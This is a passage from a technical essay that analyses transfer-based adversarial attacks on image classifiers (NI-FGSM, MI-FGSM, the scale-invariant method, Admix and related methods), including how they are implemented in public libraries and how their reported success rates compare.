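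NI-FGSM meets almost none of the conditions of the convex theorem. The loss of a neural network is not concave as a function of the image. If the network uses ReLU units, the loss isn't smooth in the required sense either, because its gradient can jump when a change in the image moves a unit's input across zero. The theorem also requires steps that shrink with the gradient, but sign steps stay the same size. Finally, the theorem's momentum factor rises gradually, while attackers usually keep μ at 1 from the start.

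Even if all these conditions held, the better rate wouldn't matter much over ten iterations. Nesterov's bound is the same as the bound for plain gradient steps after one step, about three times smaller after ten, and about 25 times smaller after a hundred. Faster progress on the surrogate would also add little, since I-FGSM already fools its surrogate on nearly every image within ten steps. The case for NI-FGSM therefore has to rest on experiments.

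### How far ahead the attack looks

The first line of NI-FGSM also differs from Nesterov's method in where it places the look-ahead point. Nesterov's method places it exactly where momentum alone would carry $x_t$. In NI-FGSM, momentum alone would move every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of $g_t$, but the look-ahead omits the sign function and moves each value by the corresponding entry of $\alpha\mu g_t$. The length of the look-ahead step therefore depends on the size of the accumulated gradient, which depends on how the attack normalises gradients.

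Lin and colleagues' formula divides by the L1 norm, as MI-FGSM does. On the usual image, with $N$ = 268,203 values, the average absolute value in a normalised gradient is therefore $1/N$, or about 0.0000037. With μ = 1, the absolute values of the accumulated gradient after $t$ steps sum to at most $t$, a limit that it reaches only if no gradient ever cancels another. The average jump is then at most

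$$\frac{\alpha\, t}{N} = \frac{1.6 \times 9}{268{,}203} \approx 0.00005$$

levels on the scale from 0 to 255, for the last of ten steps. Nobody would expect the gradient of a network to change noticeably over such a distance. At the second step the average jump is only 0.000006 levels. An attack that stores pixel values between 0 and 1 as 32-bit numbers will lose a jump of that size to rounding at every pixel value above one half.

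Some programs instead divide the gradient by its mean absolute value, which is the L1 norm divided by $N$. Each normalised gradient then has an average absolute value of 1, and the average jump can reach $\alpha t$. The table compares the two normalisations, with α = 1.6 and μ = 1.

| Gradients accumulated | Largest average jump, L1 norm | Largest average jump, mean absolute value | Actual move of each pixel value |
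|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000006 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.00005 | 14.4 | 1.6 |

The figures in the two middle columns are upper limits. If successive gradients had unrelated signs, the accumulated total would grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, and the average jump after nine gradients would be about 4.8 levels, still three times as long as the actual move. Normalizing by the L1 norm puts the look-ahead point very close to the current point, while normalizing by the mean puts it well past the point the attack is about to reach.

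The attack can even take its gradient at an image outside the perturbation budget. After nine steps, a pixel value with a steady, average-sized gradient has moved 14.4 levels from the original, and the jump adds another 14.4. The look-ahead image then differs from the original by 28.8 levels at that pixel, although the budget is 16.

### Why MI-FGSM is unaffected

For MI-FGSM the choice makes no difference. Dividing by the mean absolute value gives $N$ times the result of dividing by the L1 norm, and $N$ is the same at every step. If both versions start from zero and add up gradients taken at the same images, one accumulated gradient is always $N$ times the other:

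$$g_t^{mean} = N\, g_t^{L1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{sign}(g_t^{mean}) = \mathrm{sign}(g_t^{L1})$$

Both versions therefore produce the same next image and compute the same next gradient. In the earlier two-pixel example, $N$ is 2, so dividing by the mean would double the accumulated gradients, for example from (0.7, 0.1) to (1.4, 0.2), without changing their signs.

NI-FGSM also moves the image by the sign of the accumulated gradient, but it computes the look-ahead point from the accumulated gradient without taking its sign, so the factor $N$ remains there. Dividing by the mean is therefore equivalent to dividing by the L1 norm and making the look-ahead 268,203 times longer. From the second step on, the two versions compute their gradients at different images, so their accumulated gradients are no longer multiples of each other.

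A programmer adapting MI-FGSM code can therefore turn one version of NI-FGSM into the other without noticing, because every test of the MI-FGSM code would give the same results.

### What public implementations do

Public implementations differ. The NI-FGSM code in Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, divides the gradient by its mean absolute value and adds the look-ahead without clipping the resulting image. With the default budget of 8 and ten steps of 2, the average jump before the last step can reach 18 levels, more than twice the budget. The library's MI-FGSM code and a TensorFlow script on GitHub for a momentum attack also divide by the mean, but in those two this has no effect on the result.

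ARES, a library from Tsinghua University, divides by the true L1 norm. Its attack combines NI-FGSM with Lin and colleagues' other technique, averaging over scaled copies of the image, but it uses only one copy by default, which leaves plain NI-FGSM. With the default 20 steps of one level each, the average look-ahead jump on an image of 299 by 299 pixels never exceeds 0.00007 levels, so in practice the default attack is MI-FGSM.

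Lin and colleagues probably divided by the mean themselves, even though their paper gives the L1 norm. Their GitHub README credits an earlier "Momentum Attack" program, and Torchattacks describes its combined attack, which divides by the mean, as a modification of their code. This evidence is indirect, since the library's programmers could have changed the normalisation. But experiments in which NI-FGSM clearly beats MI-FGSM also suggest that the mean was used. With the L1 norm, the look-ahead jump would be only 0.00005 levels, which might flip the sign at a few pixels where the accumulated gradient is almost zero but could hardly raise the success rate by several percentage points.

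### NI-FGSM against MI-FGSM

Lin and colleagues compared the two attacks at 4 to 16 iterations. NI-FGSM had the higher black-box success rate for the same number of iterations, so it needed fewer iterations to reach a given rate. They published this comparison only as curves. The paper's settings are also inconsistent, since it lists 16 iterations with a step size of 1.6, but its own rule, α = ε/T, would give 1.0. If the code divides by the mean, the average jump before the last of 16 steps can reach 24 levels with a step size of 1.6 and 15 levels with a step size of 1.0.

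Two of the same researchers later worked on *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which compares both attacks on the standard test and reports full results. It uses a 101-layer ResNet v2 in place of the 152-layer one. For each surrogate, the table gives the average success rate, in percent, over its three normally trained victims and, separately, over the three ensemble adversarially trained ones.

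| Surrogate | MI-FGSM, normal victims | NI-FGSM, normal victims | MI-FGSM, adv. trained victims | NI-FGSM, adv. trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Inception v4 | 47.6 | 53.7 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.8 | 54.9 | 16.2 | 15.3 |
| ResNet v2, 101 layers | 53.1 | 60.3 | 19.5 | 19.0 |

NI-FGSM did better in all twelve combinations of surrogate and normally trained victim, by an average of 6 points and a range of 0.6 to 8.4. The look-ahead gave no benefit against the adversarially trained victims. NI-FGSM was behind in nine of those twelve combinations, tied in one and ahead in two, and no difference was larger than 1.5 points. The result was similar when Wang, Lin and colleagues attacked all four normally trained networks at once. NI-FGSM gained 1.5 points on the ens3 model and lost 0.6 and 0.9 on the other two.

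A more recent test by another group found a much smaller lead. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* includes both attacks in its ResNet-34 test, which used half the usual budget. The success rates in percent were:

| Victim | MI-FGSM | NI-FGSM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 36.8 | 38.1 | 1.3 |
| VGG-16 | 47.2 | 48.6 | 1.4 |
| MobileNet v2 | 45.8 | 46.1 | 0.3 |
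| ViT-S | 17.4 | 17.8 | 0.4 |
| ConViT-B | 12.3 | 12.8 | 0.5 |
| Visformer-S | 19.0 | 19.6 | 0.6 |
| Swin-T | 25.9 | 27.4 | 1.5 |

The last four victims are vision transformers or hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks. NI-FGSM leads on all seven, but the results are not independent, because every victim classified the same 1,000 adversarial images. If the look-ahead helped on a few dozen of those images by chance, the gain could show up on several victims at once.

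Such success rates can vary even when the settings and surrogate are the same. Wang, Lin and colleagues report one of their new attacks in two tables, and its success rate on Inception v4 is 72.7% in one and 74.4% in the other. That gap is larger than any between MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM in the ResNet-34 test.

The halved budget may explain part of the difference between the two groups' results. With ten steps, a budget of 8 means a step size of 0.8, so even if the code divides by the mean, the average jump can't exceed 7.2 levels. The surrogates and most of the victims also differ, and neither group varied the jump length on its own.

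NI-FGSM does not keep its lead in either of the ResNet-34 paper's two further comparisons. The first tests images made on ResNet-34 against nine defences and defended models. NI-FGSM was ahead on four, behind on four and level on one. The only difference above 1 point was on NRP, a defence designed to clean the image before classification, where the success rate rose from 35.7% to 39.0%. The second comparison uses Inception v3, Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2 together as surrogates, and the table gives the success rates on three other victim models.

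| Victim | MI-FGSM | NI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 101 layers | 32.2 | 29.5 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 48.0 | 45.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ens. adv. trained | 31.7 | 31.0 |

In this test NI-FGSM was also slightly weaker on all three surrogates, for example with a success rate of 91.8% against 93.1% on Inception-ResNet v2. Wang, Lin and colleagues found the opposite with four surrogates and a budget of 16: NI-FGSM raised the success rate on Inception-ResNet v2 from 95.0% to 99.2%. These conflicting results leave it unclear whether the look-ahead makes the attack a better optimiser, even on the networks whose gradients it uses. NI-FGSM has a fairly clear advantage when an attacker uses one surrogate with a budget of 16 against normally trained victims. Under other conditions its advantage is small or absent.

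### Looking ahead along the last gradient

Wang, Lin and colleagues accepted that looking ahead helps but doubted that the accumulated gradient is the right direction for it. Momentum gives a stable direction because it includes gradients from many earlier images, and these may be a poor guide to the loss around the current one. Their pre-gradient attack, PI-FGSM, looks ahead along the most recent gradient only:

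$$x_t^{pre} = x_t + \alpha\,\tilde g_t, \qquad \tilde g_{t+1} = \nabla_x J(x_t^{pre},y)$$

The attack then divides $\tilde g_{t+1}$ by its L1 norm, adds it to the accumulated gradient and takes a sign step as before. Momentum still determines the move, but no longer where the attack computes its gradient. The cost remains one gradient per step. (Other papers, including the ResNet-34 one, use the abbreviation PI-FGSM for an unrelated patch-wise attack.)

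Their second attack, the enhanced momentum method or EMI-FGSM, computes gradients at several points on a line through the current image and averages them:

$$\bar g_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x J(x_t + c_i\,\bar g_t,\; y)$$

Here $\bar g_t$ is the average gradient from the previous step, and the coefficients $c_i$ are spaced evenly between −7 and 7. Wang, Lin and colleagues use $n$ = 11 points, so five are ahead of the current image, one is the image itself and five are behind it. The table gives success rates in percent for images made on Inception v3.

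| Victim | NI-FGSM | PI-FGSM | EMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 51.9 | 60.2 | 72.7 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 50.4 | 59.1 | 69.9 |
| ResNet v2, 101 layers | 41.0 | 49.0 | 59.5 |
| Inception v3, ens3 | 13.4 | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Inception v3, ens4 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 19.9 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ens. adv. trained | 5.7 | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| *Gradients per step* | *1* | *1* | *11* |

Over all four surrogates, PI-FGSM beat NI-FGSM by 6 to 9 points on every normally trained victim, slightly more than NI-FGSM had gained over MI-FGSM. It also did better in 11 of the 12 pairings of a surrogate with an adversarially trained victim, by up to 4 points. When all four normally trained networks were used together as surrogates, it raised the success rate on the adversarially trained victims by 7 to 11 points.

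These results show that a different look-ahead can outperform NI-FGSM's with the same amount of computation. Wang, Lin and colleagues blame the direction of NI-FGSM's look-ahead, but PI-FGSM also changes the distance. If a program divides gradients by their mean absolute value, NI-FGSM's average jump can grow from 1.6 to 14.4 levels during an attack, while a jump along a single normalised gradient would average 1.6 at every step. PI-FGSM's advantage might therefore come from its shorter jumps.

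In the formula given by Wang, Lin and colleagues, PI-FGSM doesn't normalise the look-ahead gradient. Its jump is therefore short while the surrogate assigns high probability to the true label, and can become many times longer once the surrogate misclassifies the input. Their experiment didn't give both jumps the same length, so it doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

### Averaging on both sides of the image

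EMI-FGSM gains more than PI-FGSM but needs eleven times as many gradients, and its design makes it doubtful that looking ahead produces the gain. The sampling points lie symmetrically around the current image, so if the curvature of the loss is constant, the average of their gradients is exactly the gradient at the current image. EMI-FGSM would then do the same as MI-FGSM, without the correction factor $1-\alpha h$ that distinguishes Nesterov's method from the heavy-ball method. Any difference from MI-FGSM must come from places where the curvature varies and averaging smooths the gradient.

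The ResNet-34 test confirms that EMI-FGSM transfers better. EMI-FGSM beat NI-FGSM on all seven victim models, by 4 to 14 points. In the test with three surrogates, it led by 18 to 19 points on each held-out model. But it changed the images more noticeably, with a Fréchet Inception distance of 43.4, compared with 31.6 for NI-FGSM.

Wang, Lin and colleagues varied the number of sampled points and the distribution and range of their coefficients. With a single point, EMI-FGSM becomes MI-FGSM and transferred worst. The success rate rose quickly as the number of points increased to 11, then slowly after that. Whether the coefficients were evenly spaced or drawn from a uniform or normal distribution made little difference, with rates between 73.0% and 74.7% on Inception v4. Widening the range of the coefficients helped up to about ±3, made little difference between ±4 and ±7, and slightly reduced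 transfer beyond that.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested ENI-FGSM, which keeps the averaging but places its points along the accumulated gradient, as NI-FGSM does with its single point. It transferred considerably less well than EMI-FGSM. They take this as further evidence that the accumulated gradient contains too much old information to describe the surroundings of the current image. The objection about distance applies here too. ENI-FGSM multiplies the same coefficients by the accumulated gradient, which tends to grow as the attack adds gradients to it, so the points can spread further apart as the attack proceeds.

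A third version, ERI-FGSM, chooses its points by adding random noise of at most one step size to each pixel value, without using a gradient. It was considerably weaker than EMI-FGSM against normally trained victims but slightly stronger against adversarially trained ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that noisy images may be more similar to the ones the adversarially trained victims were trained on.

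## Scale invariance: averaging gradients over copies with scaled pixel values

MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM each compute one gradient per step, from one version of the image. The scale-invariant method (SIM), which Lin and colleagues introduced alongside NI-FGSM in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, instead averages the gradients from several copies of the image with smaller pixel values. "Scale" refers only to the pixel values, and every copy has the same height and width as the original.

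Copy number $i$ is the image divided by a power of two:

$$S_i(x) = \frac{x}{2^i}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, m-1$$

With the usual five copies ($m = 5$), the factors are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The attack looks for one image within the budget that raises the average loss over all the copies:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} J(S_i(x^{adv}),\, y) \qquad \text{with} \quad \|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

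The copies exist only while the attack computes gradients. The victim model receives $x^{adv}$ itself, with its pixel values unscaled.

### Dark copies and grey copies

The effect of the division depends on which colour has the value zero. If a program stores pixel values between 0 and 1, zero is black and halving darkens the image. Inception networks conventionally take values between −1 and 1, where zero is a medium grey, so halving moves every pixel towards grey. The table shows how two pixel values, 200 and 40 on the scale from 0 to 255, change across the five copies.

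| Factor | Values stored from 0 to 1 | Values stored from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 and 40 | 200 and 40 |
| 1/2 | 100 and 20 | 164 and 84 |
| 1/4 | 50 and 10 | 146 and 106 |
| 1/8 | 25 and 5 | 137 and 117 |
| 1/16 | 12.5 and 2.5 | 132 and 122 |

The contrast between the two pixels shrinks from 160 levels to 10 in both columns, so the columns differ only in brightness. The perturbation shrinks in proportion to the contrast, so a change of 16 levels in the full image becomes a change of one level in the last copy. The programs work with fractions, so they lose no detail to rounding to whole levels.

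Torchattacks and ARES both take images with pixel values between 0 and 1, so dividing those values makes darker copies. A program that converts the image to the range from −1 to 1 before dividing makes greyer ones. Both approaches follow the formula, but they compute gradients at different images.

### Loss-preserving transformations and model augmentation

Attacking several networks at once makes adversarial examples transfer better, but the attacker has to obtain or train those networks. Lin and colleagues wanted to get additional models from a single one, and they justified SIM with two definitions.

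A loss-preserving transformation is a change $T$ to the image that leaves the loss roughly the same for every image $x$ with true label $y$:

$$J(T(x), y) \approx J(x, y)$$

Model augmentation means deriving a new model from an existing one by placing such a transformation in front of it:

$$f'(x) = f(T(x))$$

If halving the pixel values preserves the loss, then a network that first halves its input is, by this definition, a new model that classifies about as well as the original. In that case, SIM with five copies attacks five models that all have the same weights.

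SI-NI-FGSM combines this with the look-ahead. It changes only how NI-FGSM obtains its gradient, and each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the look-ahead image $x_t^{nes}$ as in NI-FGSM.
2. Divide the look-ahead image by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $2^{m-1}$, and compute the gradient of the loss for each copy.
3. Average the gradients:

$$\bar g_{t+1} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\nabla_x J(x_t^{nes}/2^i,\, y)$$

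4. Normalise the average, add it to the accumulated gradient and take the sign step from $x_t$, again as in NI-FGSM.

This is NI-FGSM when $m = 1$. Removing the look-ahead in step 1 gives SIM with plain momentum, which later papers usually just call SIM. Each iteration computes $m$ gradients instead of one.

### How invariant the loss is

Lin and colleagues tested the assumption by multiplying 1,000 images by different factors and measuring the average loss, which stayed nearly flat for factors from 0.1 to 1.3. The fifth copy is scaled by 1/16, or 0.0625, which is outside this range, so the test doesn't fully justify the standard setting.

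A flat average loss under scaling is also a weaker condition than the definition, which requires scaling to preserve the loss on every image. Suppose scaling raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.6 on half of the images and lowers it from 1.1 to 0.6 on the other half. The average is 0.6 before and after, but the loss has changed on every image.

The invariance must break down at some scale factor below 0.1. As the factor approaches zero, all images turn into the same black or grey rectangle, and the network gives it one fixed set of probabilities. The test set in *Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021), a later attack built on SIM, has one image from each of 1,000 classes. On such a set, the average loss for the rectangle is at least ln 1000, or about 6.9, whatever the probabilities are, compared with about 0.1 for a confident correct answer.

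Adding copies therefore stops helping at some point. In *Boost Adversarial Transferability by Uniform Scale and Mix Mask Method*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2023) varied the number of copies, using Inception v3 as the surrogate and five other networks as victims. SIM's average success rate was highest with five copies and then declined. They attribute the decline to the nearly black images. When pixel values are stored from 0 to 1, a sixth copy is scaled by 1/32, which turns pure white into level 8 of 255.

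Their remedy, the uniform scale method, spaces the factors evenly between a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $H$:

$$U_i(x) = \left(L + i\,\frac{H-L}{m-1}\right)x, \qquad i = 0, \dots, m-1$$

With $L$ = 0.1, $H$ = 0.75 and five copies, the factors are 0.1, 0.26, 0.43, 0.59 and 0.75. Up to five copies, this method performed about as well as SIM. Beyond five, its success rate kept rising while SIM's fell.

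When Wang, Ying and colleagues tried lower bounds from 0 to 0.3, transfer was clearly best at 0.1, where Lin and colleagues' flat range also begins. This supports the idea that the network must still recognise the copy. The limit isn't strict, though, because SIM did best with five copies, one of which is scaled by 0.0625.

### Why perfect invariance would make the copies useless

If the loss were exactly invariant, SIM would not work at all. Suppose that for some factor $c$ the equation $J(cx, y) = J(x, y)$ holds for every image $x$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$, with the chain rule on the left, gives

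$$c\,(\nabla J)(cx,\, y) = \nabla J(x,\, y)$$

The left side is the gradient that SIM computes for the copy with factor $c$. It equals the gradient of the unscaled image, so if the equation holds for all five factors, the average of the five gradients equals that gradient too. SI-NI-FGSM would then produce the same adversarial images as NI-FGSM, with five times the computation.

Gradients can differ even when the loss is approximately invariant, because two functions can have almost equal values and very different slopes. Adding 0.01 sin(1000$x$) to a function of one variable changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by up to 10. The loss curves that Lin and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence about whether the gradients agree.

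SIM needs scaled copies that the surrogate still classifies correctly when clean, so that raising the loss still attacks the right label. It also needs the copies to have different gradients. These requirements conflict because a scaling factor close to 1 preserves the loss very well but largely repeats the original gradient, while a factor close to 0 changes the gradient but makes the image unrecognisable to the network.

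The experiments with the upper bound fit this. Wang, Ying and colleagues set the lower bound to 0.1 and varied the upper bound from 0.5 to 1. Most values made little difference, but transfer was lower at 1, where the set includes the unscaled image. They suspect that the unscaled image causes overfitting to the surrogate. If preserving the loss were all that mattered, the unscaled image would be the best copy, since its loss doesn't change by definition. SIM always includes the unscaled image, but this probably reduces SIM's transfer only slightly at five copies, since the two methods have similar success rates there.

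### How much each copy counts

The factor $c$ in the derivation also matters in practice, because implementations differ in whether they include it. Torchattacks differentiates with respect to the unscaled image, so the chain rule multiplies the gradient of copy $i$ by $1/2^i$. ARES differentiates with respect to each scaled copy and adds the results without that factor. Wang, Ying and colleagues use the unscaled image in their equation for SIM but the transformed copy in the pseudocode for their own attack in the same paper.

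If the loss is nearly scale-invariant, the gradient with respect to the copy scaled by 1/16 is about 16 times as large as the gradient with respect to the original image. Torchattacks cancels this factor and gives all five copies about equal weight. In ARES, the gradient sizes are in the proportion 1 : 2 : 4 : 8 : 16, so the darkest copy contributes 16/31 of the total, or 52%, and the unscaled image 3%.

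If the gradients with respect to the copies are instead all about the same size, ARES weights the copies equally, and Torchattacks gives 52% to the unscaled image and 3% to the darkest copy. Normalising each copy's gradient separately would remove the difference, but both programs divide by a norm or a mean only after combining the gradients.

The weights matter because SIM relies on the copies' gradients pointing in different directions, so the weights can affect the sign of the total at many pixels. Two studies that report results for "SIM with five copies" may therefore have tested noticeably different attacks.

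### Does batch normalisation cause the invariance?

Lin and colleagues did not know why the loss changes so little, and they guessed that batch normalisation might be the cause. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each channel of a network's internal responses and divides by a standard deviation. During training, it computes both from the current batch of images. If every image in the batch is halved, the responses of a first convolutional layer without a bias are halved too, along with their mean and standard deviation, and the factor cancels:

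$$\frac{c\,u - c\,\bar u}{c\,s} = \frac{u - \bar u}{s}$$

Here $u$ is a response to the unscaled image, and $\bar u$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel over the batch. (Real layers add a tiny constant to the variance, so the cancellation isn't quite perfect.)

At test time, however, the layer uses a mean and standard deviation stored during training. These do not change with the input, so the factor stays:

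$$\frac{c\,u - \bar u_{stored}}{s_{stored}}$$

At test time, batch normalisation applies a fixed multiplication and shift, so it can't compensate for a darker image. If the stored mean is 2, the stored standard deviation is 1 and the response to the unscaled image is 4, the layer outputs 2 for that image, 0 for the halved one and −1 for the one divided by four. A ReLU unit, which sets negative values to zero, would turn these into 2, 0 and 0.

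The guess therefore doesn't explain why a network is invariant in normal use, but the example suggests why the copies' gradients differ. Scaling shrinks the part of a response that comes from the image but doesn't change the stored mean, so some units switch off and others switch on. Because the gradient passes only through active units, it passes through a different set of units for each copy. If batch normalisation cancelled the factor, as it does during training, the copies would be identical from the first layer on and SIM would have no benefit.

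SIM also works on VGG-16, a network that normally has no batch normalisation because its original design predates the technique. Wang, Ying and colleagues used it as one of their surrogates. Averaged over the five victims, SIM succeeded on 78% of the images made on VGG-16, compared with 51% for an attack based on shifted copies. On ResNet-50, which does use batch normalisation, the averages were 83% and 58%, so SIM's lead was similar on both networks. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns the attack's success rather than the flatness of the loss.

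Training may be a better explanation. Many training programs randomly change the brightness and contrast of images, and a network trained on these variations should learn to keep the same prediction when an image becomes darker or greyer. The original photographs also differ in exposure.

### The measured gain

With Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the victim, Lin and colleagues found that adding scale copies to the look-ahead attack raised its success rate from 52.6% (NI-FGSM) to 76.0% (SI-NI-FGSM). The comparison includes neither MI-FGSM nor SIM with plain momentum, so it doesn't show what scale copies achieve without the look-ahead, or whether the look-ahead still helps with them.

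Wang, He and colleagues later measured both missing attacks on the same pair of networks. Together, the two papers give results for all four combinations, again in percent.

| | One copy | Five scale copies |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 43.6 | 69.4 |
| Momentum with look-ahead | 52.6 | 76.0 |

The scale copies add 26 points without the look-ahead and 23 points with it. The look-ahead adds 9 points with one copy and 7 points with five. The two gains are therefore largely additive, and the scale copies account for most of the total gain.

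Because the rows come from different papers, small differences between them mean little. Wang, He and colleagues used ten iterations, while Lin and colleagues list 16. Kun He worked on both papers, but Wang, Ying and colleagues, at another university, measured a similar 67.3% for SIM with plain momentum. The effect of the scale copies is far larger than these differences.

Wang, He and colleagues report the following success rates, in percent, on the other victims of the standard test when Inception v3 is the surrogate.

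| Victim | MI-FGSM | SIM with momentum | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 42.4 | 67.3 | 24.9 |
| ResNet v2, 101 layers | 35.7 | 62.7 | 27.0 |
| Inception v3, ens3 | 13.1 | 32.5 | 19.4 |
| Inception v3, ens4 | 12.8 | 30.7 | 17.9 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ens. adv. trained | 6.2 | 17.3 | 11.1 |

SIM more than doubles the success rate on all three ensemble adversarially trained models, where the look-ahead gave no benefit. But with this surrogate, more than two thirds of the adversarial images still fail against ens3, and more than four fifths fail against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. Inception-ResNet v2 was a better surrogate for attacking these models, with success rates of 56.3%, 48.3% and 42.8%.

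### Admix: adding other images to the copies

SIM's copies all show the same picture. Wang, He and colleagues kept the scale factors and added a faint second picture. Their attack, Admix, computes gradients on

$$\tilde x = \gamma_i\,(x + \eta\, x'), \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{1}{2^i}$$

where $x'$ is a random image from another class and η is its strength, usually 0.2. At each step the attack draws three such images and scales each mixture by SIM's five factors, which makes 15 gradients. It averages them and continues as in MI-FGSM. The label is still that of $x$, and with η = 0, Admix becomes SIM.

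Admix adapts mixup, a training technique that blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportion. Mixup on its own was of little use for attacks. Its attack success rate on Inception v4 was 44.2%, against 43.6% for MI-FGSM, while success on the surrogate fell from 100% to 71.8%. Wang, He and colleagues suggested that the second image can take up too much of the blend, and that the blended label makes the attack follow gradients for the wrong class.

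They tested these reasons by changing one element at a time. Mixup transferred better when it kept the original label. Admix with blended labels did better than either form of mixup, and standard Admix, with a weak second image and the original label, did best. Adding more than three images tended to lower success on normally trained victim models but still raised it on adversarially trained ones.

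With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Admix reached 82.6% on Inception v4, compared with 69.4% for SIM. It gained 13 to 14 points over SIM on the three normally trained victims and 2 to 9 points on the adversarially trained ones. Part of this gain may come from the larger number of gradients, although SIM performs worse with more than five scale copies.

Wang, He and colleagues suggest that the added image moves the mixture closer to the decision boundary, where the gradient gives a more accurate direction. To test this, they replaced the addition with Cutmix, which pastes a patch from another image over part of the original and need not bring the image closer to a boundary. Cutmix did better than SIM on normally trained victims and worse on adversarially trained ones, but much worse than Admix on both. This shows that the way another image is brought in matters, but it only weakly supports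 the boundary explanation, because Cutmix also hides part of the original and they didn't measure any image's distance from a boundary.

Wang, Ying and colleagues object that a faint addition isn't faint everywhere. If a pixel has the value 10 in the original and 200 in the added image, Admix turns it into 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 50, and four fifths of that comes from the added image. The addition can also only brighten pixels when values run from 0 to 1. They instead use the second image as a mask that multiplies the first:

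$$x^m = \big((1-r)\mathbf{1} + 2r\,x'\big)\odot x$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\mathbf 1$ is an image in which every value is 1. With $r$ = 0.5, which worked best, a black pixel in $x'$ halves the corresponding pixel in $x$ and a white one multiplies it by 1.5. The mask therefore scales each pixel value by its own factor, where SIM uses a single factor for the whole image, and black pixels in $x$ stay black.

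Their combined attack, US-MM, uses both evenly spaced factors and the mask. The success rates below are percentages for images made on Inception v3.

| Victim | SIM | Admix | US-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.3 | 80.1 | 91.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 64.6 | 75.3 | 89.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 68.5 | 81.3 | 91.5 |
| Inception v4 | 67.3 | 81.6 | 92.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 64.5 | 81.9 | 93.0 |
| *Gradients per step* | *5* | *15* | *15* |

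US-MM beats Admix by 10 to 15 points here with the same number of gradients. The researchers had chosen its bounds and mask strength using this surrogate and these victims, which probably inflates the lead. With the other five surrogates, US-MM still led on every victim, but by only 2 to 12 points. SIM's own factors combined with the mask also did much better than Admix, so the mask helps even without evenly spaced factors.

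### Copies as an implicit ensemble

*Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye et al., 2026) returns to the idea behind model augmentation under a different name. It describes an attack with transformed copies as an implicit ensemble, whose members are the surrogate $f$ preceded by different transformations, $f(T_1(x)), f(T_2(x))$ and so on. An ordinary ensemble consists of networks with different weights or architectures, and averaging their gradients tends to keep what they have in common and suppress what is peculiar to one of them. The members of an implicit ensemble share all their weights, so they can differ only through the transformation and how the network encodes the transformed image.

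According to Liu, Ye and colleagues, this difference lies in the network's front end, its first layers. They argue that two copies that look different to a person are likely to give redundant gradients if they produce almost the same response in those layers. The differences should also involve features that other architectures respond to, since differences specific to the surrogate would again lead to overfitting.

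The emphasis has shifted since Lin and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a transformation preserve the loss, so five identical copies would count as five valid models. The implicit-ensemble account explains why those copies would be useless. It is consistent with the derivation above and with Wang, Ying and colleagues' argument for evenly spaced factors. They argue that if the factors shrink exponentially towards a lower bound, most copies in a large set end up close to that bound and have similar gradients.

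SIM is hard to explain by focusing on the front end. Halving an image's pixel values halves the response of a first convolutional layer without a bias at every position, so the pattern stays the same. If redundancy depended on this pattern, SIM should gain little, but it adds about 25 points on normally trained victims. The useful differences may instead arise in later operations, where stored means and other constants do not shrink with the image. Liu, Ye and colleagues support their starting point with a qualitative comparison of early responses to clean images in a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which often highlight overlapping parts of an object. They acknowledge that similar responses across architectures are not sufficient for transfer.

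Attacking several networks together still improves transfer when gradients are averaged over scaled copies. When Wang, He and colleagues ran SIM on four normally trained networks together, it fooled the three ensemble adversarially trained models on 78.8%, 73.9% and 59.5% of images. With the same five scale factors, the best single surrogate had reached 56.3%, 48.3% and 42.8%.

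## Why these techniques might help on unseen models

Researchers took momentum and the Nesterov look-ahead from the optimisers that train neural networks, and averaging over scaled copies resembles the way training programs turn one photograph into several. Dong and colleagues justified this borrowing with an analogy that Lin and colleagues spelled out in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. An attack adjusts an image to fool the surrogate, much as training adjusts a network's weights to fit the training data. The image is useful to the attacker if it also fools victim models, just as a network is useful if it also does well on new data.

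| Training a network | Making an adversarial image |
|---|---|
| Weights | Pixel values of the adversarial image |
| Training data | Surrogate model or models |
| Test data | Victim models |
| Generalisation | Transferability |
| Better optimiser | Momentum, look-ahead |
| More data, or altered copies of it | More surrogates, or model augmentation |

On this view, I-FGSM's near-perfect success on the surrogate and its poor success on victims correspond to a low training error and a high test error. Methods that help networks generalise should then help adversarial images transfer.

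### How far the analogy holds

Treating the image as a set of trained parameters is the least doubtful part, because both processes follow gradients of the same loss.

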